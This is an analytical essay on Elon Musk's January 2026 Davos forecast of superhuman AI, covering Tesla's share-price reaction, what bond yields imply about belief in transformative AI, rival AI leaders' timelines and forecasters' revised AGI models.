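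The time of Musk's robotaxi post is less certain, but it was probably between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. Reuters' *BUZZ-U.S. STOCKS ON THE MOVE*, a list of movers with prices from 1:30 p.m., still attributes Tesla's rise to the hoped-for approvals in Europe and China. That suggests the post was not yet out, although the item on Tesla could have been older than the prices. Hurd links to a video of the cars following the robotaxis, which was posted at 1:51 p.m., judging by the time encoded in its X ID number. By 2:30 p.m. Bloomberg News was reporting that Tesla was at session highs "after the post". Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), a copy of the same story, is stamped 2:38 p.m.

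*Why Tesla (TSLA) Stock Is Up Today* (Omotosho, 2026) reported that the shares were up 3.7 percent at 2:25 p.m. The 3:25 p.m. *Stock Market Update* showed them at almost the same level.

| New York time | Tesla | Nasdaq Composite | What was happening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Up | +1.0% | Large technology shares all higher | *Stock Market Update* |
| About 11:51 a.m. | +1.5% | About +1% | Musk had just finished speaking | Munster |
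| 1:30 p.m. | Up | +1.11% | Reuters credited the driving software | Reuters |
| 2:25 p.m. | +3.7% | Not given | Omotosho credited the Greenland deal | Omotosho |
| 2:30 p.m. | Up to +4% | Not given | Session highs after the robotaxi post | Bloomberg News |
| 3:25 p.m. | +3.67% | +0.9% | Market slightly below its highs | *Stock Market Update* |
| 4 p.m. (close) | +4.15% | +0.91% | | *Stock Market Update* |

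Tesla's shares were up 1.5 percent, at about $438, when Musk left the stage, and they closed more than $11 above that. Nearly two-thirds of the day's rise therefore came after the talk, while the Nasdaq fell slightly.

### Who credited what

Most reports linked the rise to Tesla's robotaxis, including those from Bloomberg News, Molla, Electrek and Asianet Newsable, Schwab Network's *Thursday's Final Takeaways* (2026) and CBT News' *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin*. The Standard's Reuters report said the shares were up about 3 percent after posts about the driverless rides circulated. Electrek was among the most definite, writing that most of the day's gain came after Musk shared the announcement, which it considered misleading.

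FXOpen credited Optimus for the rise. In a note the next morning, it described Musk's plan to sell the robots, and his idea that they could one day account for 80 percent of Tesla's value, as "strong bullish catalysts". The note did not mention the robotaxis. Munster, writing before the robotaxi post, was much less enthusiastic about Optimus. He called Musk's remark about it a "slight positive" because it confirmed that the project was moving forward, and recalled that a year earlier Musk had spoken of a million robots in 2027. He was more interested in the driving software because he had not expected Europe and China to approve it until 2027.

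Omotosho credited the Greenland deal, but he seems to have mixed up the days. He wrote that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, gained 1.2 percent, which was Wednesday's figure. On Thursday it gained about half a percent. He also wrote that Tesla's shares "cooled down" to a gain of 3.8 percent after an initial jump of 3.7 percent, although 3.8 percent is the larger gain.

None of these reports attributed the rise to the Davos forecast, though reporters could easily have cited it. That is some evidence that the forecast had no effect, but not proof, because market reporters usually have only a few minutes to find a plausible reason and tend to pick the most recent headline.

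Other companies' shares also help explain Tesla's rise. Uber and Lyft, whose drivers would compete with robotaxis, fell more than 3 percent during the day before recovering some of the loss. Neither the Greenland deal nor a robot for sale in 2027 can explain that fall. The Austin news fits it well, though Waymo's opening in Miami may have contributed. If investors had suddenly decided that superhuman AI was a year or two away, the makers of AI chips should have gained, but an index of chipmakers rose only 0.2 percent, less than the market as a whole.

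### How much of the rise was Tesla's own

Economists separate the effect of a company's own news from that of the wider market by calculating the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's move that the market's move does not explain. The Nasdaq Composite rose 211.20 points, or 0.91 percent, to 23,436.02 (Associated Press, 2026). The next step is to estimate how much Tesla would have risen on an ordinary day when the index gained that much.

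If Tesla moves one for one with the index, the market accounts for 0.91 points of the rise, leaving an abnormal return of 4.15 − 0.91 = 3.24 percent. But Tesla is a volatile stock and may well move about twice as far as the index. In that case, the market accounts for 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points, and the abnormal return is 4.15 − 1.82 = 2.33 percent. Under these two assumptions, between $10 and $14 of the $17.92 rise was specific to Tesla.

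A multiple of two may even be too low. On Wednesday, when the main news was about tariffs, Tesla rose about two and a half times as much as the Nasdaq. The same multiple on Thursday would reduce the abnormal return to just under 1.9 percent. But one day is a very small sample, and a proper estimate would use months of daily prices.

Just after Musk's talk, Tesla was up 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq about 1 percent. Tesla's abnormal return was therefore half a percentage point if the stock is assumed to move one-for-one with the index, and minus half a point if it is assumed to move twice as much, so it had not clearly beaten the market by the time he finished. Between then and the close, the shares gained about 2.6 percent while the index barely moved, so the abnormal return for the afternoon is nearly the same under either assumption.

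The robotaxis are therefore the most likely cause of most of the rise, but one day's trading can't prove it. Tesla's shares often move a lot for no obvious reason. AlphaQuery's *Tesla, Inc. (TSLA)* (2026) puts their annualized volatility over the previous 150 days at 45.75 percent. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.9 percent. Thursday's rise was less than one and a half times that. Omotosho counted 37 moves of more than 5 percent in the previous year. Meta, the owner of Facebook, rose 5.66 percent the same day for reasons unrelated to Musk.

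The causes also overlap. Musk told his Davos audience that self-driving was essentially solved, and about two hours later he offered what looked like a demonstration. Some investors may have bought because of the two together. Others may have read about the talk over lunch and bought in the afternoon, in which case the robotaxis explain less of the rise than the timeline suggests. Researchers isolate the effect of one kind of announcement by averaging many examples, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. Gary Marcus has argued that Musk's AI forecasts serve Tesla's share price, and testing that would require averaging the share price's response to every forecast since 2024.

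### What believers would do to interest rates

Tesla's share price would be an awkward measure of belief in superhuman AI even on a day with no other news, since such AI might make the company's robots valuable or might help its competitors more. Interest rates could be a better measure. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if people expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as AI that either makes the economy grow enormously faster or causes human extinction.

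The argument is that people who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. Those who expect to be richer also have some reason to borrow against their future wealth. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so interest rates rise.

A standard equation for this is r = ρ + θg, where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. Impatience is measured by ρ, which includes the chance of not living to enjoy one's savings, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent but people saw a 5 percent chance of extinction every year, ρ would rise by about 5 points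 and the real rate would be about 8 percent. Real people are uncertain and disagree, so actual rates wouldn't match these figures exactly, but a widespread belief in either outcome should raise real rates noticeably.

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields, the returns buyers get by holding bonds until they are repaid, moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks, and this was true of ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. Under an equation like the one above, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. Either is a surprising response to impressive new AI. There were few releases to study, and plenty of other news affects bonds, but the result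 gives no sign that investors were gradually coming to expect transformative AI.

US government bond yields barely moved on 22 January. The ten-year yield closed unchanged at 4.25 percent and the 30-year yield fell by 0.02 percentage points to 4.85 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026). Yields on two- to five-year bonds, which cover most of the period Musk was talking about, rose by 0.01 or 0.02 points. *Bond Market Update* attributes the early selling to strong economic data. At 12:28 p.m., soon after Musk's talk, the ten-year and 30-year yields were each 0.01 points above their closing levels, according to an earlier edition of the update.

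These yields include expected inflation. The US Treasury's auction of $21 billion of new ten-year inflation-protected bonds that day gave an unusually direct measurement of the real rate. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) gives a real yield of 1.940 percent. Enna (2026), in *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS*, had called the auction the hardest to forecast in a decade because of Greenland. The result fell between the week's low of 1.82 percent for similar bonds and the Treasury's own Tuesday estimate of 1.97 percent.

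Investors had heard Musk's forecast before and could already have decided whether to believe it, so one day of flat yields does not show that they disbelieved him. The level of the real yield is more informative. These bonds run until 2036, about five years past Musk's date for AI smarter than all of humanity together, and buyers accepted less than 2 percent a year above inflation. With the values used above, buyers would accept that yield if they expected growth of about 1 percent a year and no unusual chance of extinction.

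A low real rate could be compatible with a belief in superhuman AI for several reasons. Such AI might take many years to affect the whole economy. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. People who expect it soon may have too little money to move a market of this size. I would not rule out any of these explanations in theory, but together they would have to hide a very large effect. The real yield did rise later in the year, to 2.36 percent on 13 July 2026 according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). The argument implies a rise, but this one was less than half a percentage point and has many possible explanations.

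### Tesla buys into xAI

Tesla's shares kept nearly all of their gain the next day, slipping 30 cents to $449.06, according to Friday's *Stock Market Update*. The company reported its quarterly results on 28 January. Revenue was down 3 percent from a year earlier, though slightly better than analysts had expected. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, described several surprises in the announcement: Tesla was ending production of its Model S and Model X cars, would use the factory space to build Optimus, and was investing $2 billion in xAI.

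That investment gave Tesla's shareholders a direct interest in the kind of AI the Davos forecast was about. Until then, Musk's AI predictions had mattered to them mainly because better AI might improve Tesla's cars and robots. Musk said "a lot" of investors had asked for the investment, and executives said it would save Tesla from spending similar sums on its own AI. Musk also said Tesla was giving some paid robotaxi rides in Austin, selected at random, without a safety driver. The finance chief said the service's revenue and cost per mile were not yet meaningful to discuss.

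The shares rose about 1.8 percent in after-hours trading that evening but fell the next day. Prices in the *Stock Market Update* of 30 January imply a close of $416.56 on the 29th, about $15 below Tesla's share price before Musk went to Davos. By midday on the 30th the shares were up 4.88 percent, a larger gain than on the day of the forecast, after Bloomberg reported that SpaceX was considering a merger with Tesla or xAI.

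## What other AI leaders and researchers were saying in January 2026

Musk's forecast was close to that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told another Davos audience two days earlier that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, expected it to take several years longer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thought the industry was building the wrong kind of system. Hardly any of them were responding to Musk. He stood out mainly for setting a firm deadline and not naming anything that anyone could check.

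### The dates on offer

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates Amodei and Hassabis's half-hour joint session to Tuesday 20 January. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that he had made a forecast in Paris the year before. He had expected that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Amodei replied that the forecast would not turn out to be far off.

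He then said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, or between July 2026 and January 2027. Later in the session he said AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that".

In Fortune, Kahn reported a firmer version of Amodei's forecast, in which AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He also wrote that Amodei said half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. In the transcript, Amodei said half of entry-level white-collar jobs, in one to five years. Amodei may have been blunter at other events that week, but the coverage probably left out some of his qualifications, as it did with Musk's.

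Anthropic's 2025 statement about "powerful AI" was more detailed. As quoted in jessicata's collection, it described an AI with Nobel-level intellect and the stamina for long tasks, which could also use every interface available to a person doing digital work and interact with the physical world.

Hassabis told Minton Beddoes that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", with a 50 percent chance of AI having all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He later said five to ten years. The two figures don't quite match, because a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030 would put his median forecast at the early end of that range. In 2025 he had said three to five years, according to jessicata. His forecasts have been less consistent than his reputation for caution suggests, so reports that he has "shortened" his timeline depend on which earlier figure they use.

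Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was more optimistic. Jessicata quotes him in 2025 giving a 50 percent chance of AGI within three years. The quotation doesn't define AGI, so Legg may have had a lower threshold in mind than Hassabis did.

Sam Altman of OpenAI did not go to Davos. Asked on a livestream in October 2025 when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added an earlier goal of an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. These were targets for OpenAI's own staff, not necessarily forecasts.

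Altman's statements about AGI have varied. In 2025 he said it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Late that year he suggested that it might already have gone by with surprisingly little effect on society, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He also called AGI "very under-defined" and proposed that superintelligence might mean a system that can do "a better job being President", according to The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

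In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the sceptic Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but Musk and Amodei both did within weeks.

The table compares these statements with the three readings of Musk's phrase: beating the best humans on most hard tests (A), matching the best specialists in nearly every field (B), and beating everyone at everything (C).

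| Speaker | Date of statement | What he or the company predicted | By when | Closest reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 22 January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026; no later than 2027 | A, B or C | PPC Land |
| Amodei | 20 January 2026 | AI doing most or all of software engineers' work | Perhaps 6 to 12 months | Narrower than B (one profession) | World Economic Forum |
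| Amodei | Davos week, January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | Within two years | Close to B | Kahn |
| Amodei | 20 January 2026 | AI better than humans at everything | Maybe one to two years, or a little longer | C | World Economic Forum |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | B | jessicata |
| Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 | Narrower than B (one profession) | TechRadar |
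| Legg | 2025 | AGI | 50 percent within three years | Unclear | jessicata |
| Hassabis | 20 January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50 percent by the end of the decade; five to ten years | Between B and C | World Economic Forum |
| Marcus | End of 2025 | No AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | Close to C | Marcus |
| LeCun | January 2026 | Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | No date | Rejects B and C | Kahn |

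### Where Musk was an outlier

On reading A, where "smarter than any human" means nearly the same as "better at exams", only Musk's wording was unusual. Even LeCun accepted that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, and Altman wondered aloud whether AGI had already arrived.

Under Reading B, Musk's forecast is close to Anthropic's and Amodei's. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, had also made a rough forecast in 2025 of something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Musk's date was about a year before Legg's even-odds date and about three years before Hassabis's.

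Musk was nearly alone on Reading C. Amodei's "better than humans at everything" is just as sweeping, but he said it "might" happen and left the end date open. He could easily imagine it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. Musk put it no later than 2027. No one else in the table gave a date for AI overtaking all of humanity together.

The gap between Musk's and Hassabis's forecasts is also wider than their dates suggest. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would have to match the greatest scientists, artists and elite athletes. He would not call such a system superintelligent, because Einstein did his work with an ordinary human brain. Superintelligence would have to do something no brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions. By his definitions, AI that beat every human at everything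 would already be past AGI, and he thought AGI itself was five to ten years away.

Amodei's forecast about software engineers is easier to check than Musk's, because anyone can see whether companies still need people to do the work. But one of his earlier forecasts shows that people can still disagree about how to measure the outcome. In 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, because a simple script can generate any number of them. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural measure and probably what Amodei had meant.

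Other AI leaders, like Musk, had a financial stake in what they said about AI's future. Minton Beddoes pointed out that Anthropic was raising money at an extraordinary valuation, and Amodei told her that its revenue had grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025. LeCun had just started a company to build the alternative he was recommending. Hassabis complained to Kantrowitz about people turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain", and asked why a company that believed AGI was near would sell advertising, as OpenAI was planning to do. The question was fair, but Hassabis is himself an executive at Google, the world's largest seller of online advertising.

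Amodei told Hassabis that he preferred the longer timeline and wished they had five to ten years to prepare. He thought they could not simply slow down while China was building the same technology, and he wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China.

### What Hassabis thought was missing

Hassabis expected large models like today's to be a key component of AGI but doubted that they would be enough. He told Kantrowitz that one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview in Davos, reports that he allowed for as many as four and gave even odds that transformers, the design behind today's language models, could reach AGI alone.

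One of the gaps he named, in Kahn's account, was learning from just a few examples. People who expected present methods to suffice could reply that a model needs vast amounts of data only once, during training. After that, it can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in its prompt. This works best when the task resembles something the model has already seen, so unfamiliar tasks are the real test. The gap on such tasks narrowed a great deal in 2026. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, rose from under 1 percent in March to over 70 percent in November.

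Hassabis also wanted continual learning. A language model is trained before its release, and the text it processes afterwards does not change the underlying model. Kantrowitz compared this to having a goldfish's brain. DeepMind had built programs that kept improving at board games, but Hassabis said it was not yet clear whether those techniques would work in the messier real world. Google had just released a feature that gave its Gemini models access to users' personal data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" because he wanted the model itself to change over time, which nobody had yet worked out how to do.

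Better memory is part of the same problem. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and Hassabis thought models should fill it more selectively, keeping what matters, as brains do.

Optimists reply that a model can do without continual learning if it keeps good notes and its makers release an improved version every few months. That might be enough for a lot of office work, though it would work poorly for a skill like surgery. Others were trying to make models learn continually. One forecaster in jessicata's collection gave odds of about 75 percent that a small model with roughly GPT-4's abilities would be learning constantly by February 2026. Shortly before the deadline, the forecaster cited promising papers but was unsure whether the closest of them would work at that scale. There is little public evidence that the problem was solved later in the year.

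Hassabis said AI had no idea how to plan over many years, as a student does who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. The best counterargument rests on measurements of how long a task AI can complete unaided. METR, a research group that tracks this, had said that if the trend of the previous six years continued, AI would be carrying out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to work alone for eight-hour days by mid-2026.

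They were broadly right about software, where by December leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But weak planning does less harm in programming than in most work, because a program that fails usually does so at once and the model can try again. Other planning mistakes, such as choosing the wrong degree, may not become clear for years.

Hassabis seemed to care most about originality. He thought finding a problem was much harder than solving one that somebody else had set. He told Kantrowitz that it did not matter how many Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) AI solved. AI would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. In 2025 his example had been inventing a new Riemann hypothesis, a reference to the famous conjecture about prime numbers.

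In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about as hard a problem as there is. By Hassabis's standard, this was still a lesser achievement than coming up with the question, which Riemann did in 1859.

OpenAI expected originality to come gradually. In a 2025 forecast that jessicata quotes, it predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If that is right, there may be no missing ingredient to find. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis changes his tune on AGI"), 程 (2026) describes a test Hassabis has since proposed that could help settle the matter. It would involve giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and checking whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The test would be difficult to run because modern models learn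 from far more text than survives from before 1901, and a single later textbook in the training data would ruin the result.

### Whether AI would fill the gaps itself

Amodei's answer applied to every item on Hassabis's list. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, which would be even better at both. If this loop ran fast enough, AI would discover continual learning and long-term memory, so human researchers would not have to.

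Hassabis did not reject this. When Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the following year, he and Amodei both told her to watch AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis added that world models and continual learning would need to be solved if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own". The two largely agreed about what AI could not yet do in January 2026 but, as Amodei said, disagreed about how soon AI systems would be able to build better ones on their own.

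He cautioned that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. Suppose that writing code and designing experiments take half the time needed to produce a new model, and chips and training take the other half. Even if AI did the first half instantly, new models would arrive only twice as fast.

Hassabis also objected that a chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction about it is correct, whereas a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments. He counted robotics as part of AGI, which puts hardware in the loop. He said that closing the loop in some fields might itself require AGI, in which case the loop cannot produce it. He also told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of high-bandwidth memory chips and a retreat from open research were already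 holding the industry back.

I think Amodei had the stronger argument about software and mathematics, and Hassabis about the laboratory sciences. This difference matters for the Davos forecast because AI could satisfy reading A by improving quickly at whatever is easy to check, while reading B requires it to improve in nearly every field, so the timing depends on the slow ones.

Hassabis later moved closer to Amodei's timeline. In October 2026, 程 reported, he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that his timeline kept getting shorter. He had not lowered his threshold for AGI, which still required original thought, and he still dismissed high scores on standard benchmarks as improvements at narrow tasks.

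### LeCun's case for a different design

LeCun had a more basic objection, that no amount of improvement would get language models to human-level intelligence. He spoke at AI House in Davos on 22 January, the day of Musk's interview, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He had left Meta in November, partly because it had decided to concentrate on language models, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. "They're all digging the same trench," he said of Silicon Valley. On 26 January, The New York Times published an interview in which he warned of a "dead end", as NYU Courant (2026) noted.

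He argued that language models have done so well because "language is easy" compared with the physical world, but that they lack a world model. In an April lecture at Brown University, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that will follow (Brown University, 2026).

With such a function, a machine can plan. It imagines an action, predicts the result, imagines a second action from there, and so on. It compares many such sequences and carries out the one that ends closest to its goal. A robot clearing a table could decide against pulling out the bottom plate first, without breaking anything. LeCun said he could not imagine how anyone would build AI agents that lacked this ability to foresee consequences.

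A language model, which is trained to predict the next word, can correctly predict that a dropped bottle will fall because many people have written about falling things. But LeCun doubts that text contains enough detail to guide a robot's hand. Predicting every pixel of a video would not work either. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he explains that people can foresee that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. AMI Labs therefore wants its models to learn from video while predicting at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts than to pixels.

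Hassabis rejected the "dead end" view by name, but he agreed with LeCun that world models were essential for long-term planning and for robots. He believed that Google was already on the way to one with Veo, its video generator, which has to model to some degree how liquids and objects behave in order to produce a convincing scene. He admitted that its physics was not completely accurate. A convincing video is some evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that a model can predict what will happen if a robot moves its own arm, which a robot needs to know.

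Researchers who were betting on language models could also point to the agents that LeCun could not imagine. Amodei said some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code by January 2026 and left it to the model. These agents need little foresight because they can try something, read the error message and try again. A driverless car can't learn to avoid cliffs that way. So LeCun's argument is much stronger for physical work than for computer work, where mistakes usually do little harm and can often be undone.

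In Davos, LeCun said that AI's lack of real-world understanding was why there were no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. The same day, Musk was promising domestic robots and calling self-driving essentially solved. As far as Kahn's account shows, LeCun was not replying to Musk, but his view was directly at odds with Musk's.

He has kept to this position. In *World Models*, the slides for the April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He was still making the point about robots and cars later in the year, according to The Next Web. He also asks in the slides why AI can't solve new problems the first time it sees them, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that by November it often could, at least for on-screen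 problems.

If "smarter" includes physical skill, LeCun's example of clearing a dinner table refutes reading C for as long as no robot can do it. If it includes only mental work, he had given a reason to doubt one route to such AI but had not said when another might succeed.

### Few direct answers to Musk

Researchers said a lot about superhuman AI that week, but no prominent one seems to have published a direct reply to Musk's Davos forecast in the days after he made it. Euronews (2026) put his words at the top of a list of what technology leaders had said in Davos, but journalists compiled that list, and the people on it were not necessarily responding to each other. Kahn's article on the dispute over human-level AI does not discuss Musk.

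This is partly because Amodei and Hassabis held their session on Tuesday, while Musk joined the programme late and spoke on Thursday. Musk's forecast was also old, and Marcus had already answered it in 2024 with an offer of $1 million. Amodei was a better opponent for researchers who wanted to argue against short timelines, because he had explained how he thought superhuman AI would come about.

Hassabis came closest to answering Musk directly, though he spoke before the forecast. Musk had been claiming since early January that the world had entered the singularity, the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself faster than people can understand or control. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about this in Davos, in the interview that Stellar Moments dates to 20 January. "No, I think that's very premature," he said, as quoted in LongPort's *Demis Hassabis directly refutes "the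 Singularity is here"*. He clearly disagreed with Musk, but about a different claim, since someone could think the singularity had not begun and still expect AI smarter than any human by 2027.

Four months later, Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*. He had become more excited, but he explained afterwards that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". That is a much milder idea than machines escaping human control, so his remark was less of a reversal than it sounds. Altman went further in July, saying "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk soon repeated his own claim, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

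That finally drew a reply addressed to Musk by name, Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that neither man had defined "singularity", then tried several definitions and found that none fitted. He wrote that people could still switch AI off, and that companies that had boasted of replacing workers with AI were quietly hiring people again. The rehiring is decent evidence that AI could not yet replace those workers, though a company can also rehire because it managed the technology badly.

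Marcus's most relevant test was a list of ten tasks, taken from a bet he had made with Brundage, that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, AI could do at most two of them. That bears on the Davos forecast, at least on a strict reading, but Marcus did the scoring himself, before the stronger models of the autumn came out.

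## What forecasters expected in January 2026

When Musk spoke in Davos, many professional and amateur AI forecasters had just moved their dates later. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median forecast for AGI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) made that comparison in a podcast episode recorded a week after Musk's talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines, had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030. Musk had also moved his date later, but only from 2025 to 2026. The few forecasters who published odds of superhuman AI by the end of 2026 put them below 10 percent.

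### Why the dates moved

In early 2025, forecasters expected AGI unusually soon. OpenAI had just introduced o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and were much better than earlier models at mathematics and code. In April, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. An undated copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), apparently from early 2025, shows a median forecast of April 2030 and a 25 percent chance of AGI by October 2026.

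Optimism faded in the second half of the year. Companies had trained the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Many people in the industry hoped that the skills would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but the host of the 80,000 Hours episode said that this mostly hadn't happened. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this failure had ruled out one plausible route to very rapid progress.

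Computing power was another problem. By the host's account, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it from one minute to a hundred for everyday use. Training also took a lot of computing power, since a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient as teaching a model to predict the next word. In a February postscript, 80,000 Hours added that Ord's data were thin and came from older models, so the difference could be smaller.

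People also noticed that AI was changing most workplaces less than its test scores suggested. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Others pointed out that AI companies do a lot besides write software, so free and instant code might speed up their research only modestly.

The host was not sure that any of this justified later dates. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times, and each time had found something else to scale up. Costs were also falling quickly. Late in 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it could match that result for $11. Given how much AI improved in 2026, forecasters would have done better to give these points more weight.

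The host cited a study of forecasters who had been relatively optimistic about AI at the start of 2025. On average, their revenue forecasts were far too low, at $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together when the companies reached $30 billion. Their forecasts of test scores were about right, so most people who moved their dates later had changed their minds about what the scores meant. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI.

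### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed forecast of the time was AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which came out on 31 December 2025. It is a computer model of how AI might come to automate AI research, and it has four main milestones:

- An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
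- A superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human researchers at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste.
- Top-expert-dominating AI could take over 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. The group uses this as its version of AGI.
- Superintelligence is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a typical professional, across the same range of jobs.

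The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder. It relies on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has been doubling regularly, and the model extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace the programmers.

Much depends on whether the doublings speed up. If one takes six months now and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in five years. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time, this happens in ten years, and if every doubling takes six months, it never happens. The group expects some acceleration, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

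In the second stage, progress depends on computing power for experiments and on research taste, and programming is no longer the main obstacle. AI gradually replaces the human researchers whose taste it surpasses.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model estimates whether progress accelerates. Better AI has better research taste, but the easy improvements have already been made. With the median settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 24 percent harder (2^0.315) but improves AI's research taste by only about 19 percent (2^0.248). If only taste were improving, progress would slow down, with each doubling of research speed taking 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. But Lifland was very unsure of these numbers, and in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings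 get faster. The model also assumes that the number of chips grows every year, so it can forecast superintelligence fairly soon even when better taste alone would not be enough.

The group's previous model, published with *AI 2027*, had put full coding automation in January 2027 if the doublings sped up and in September 2028 if they did not. The new one put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. (These dates are for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder.) AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows:

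| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other parameters | 1 year |

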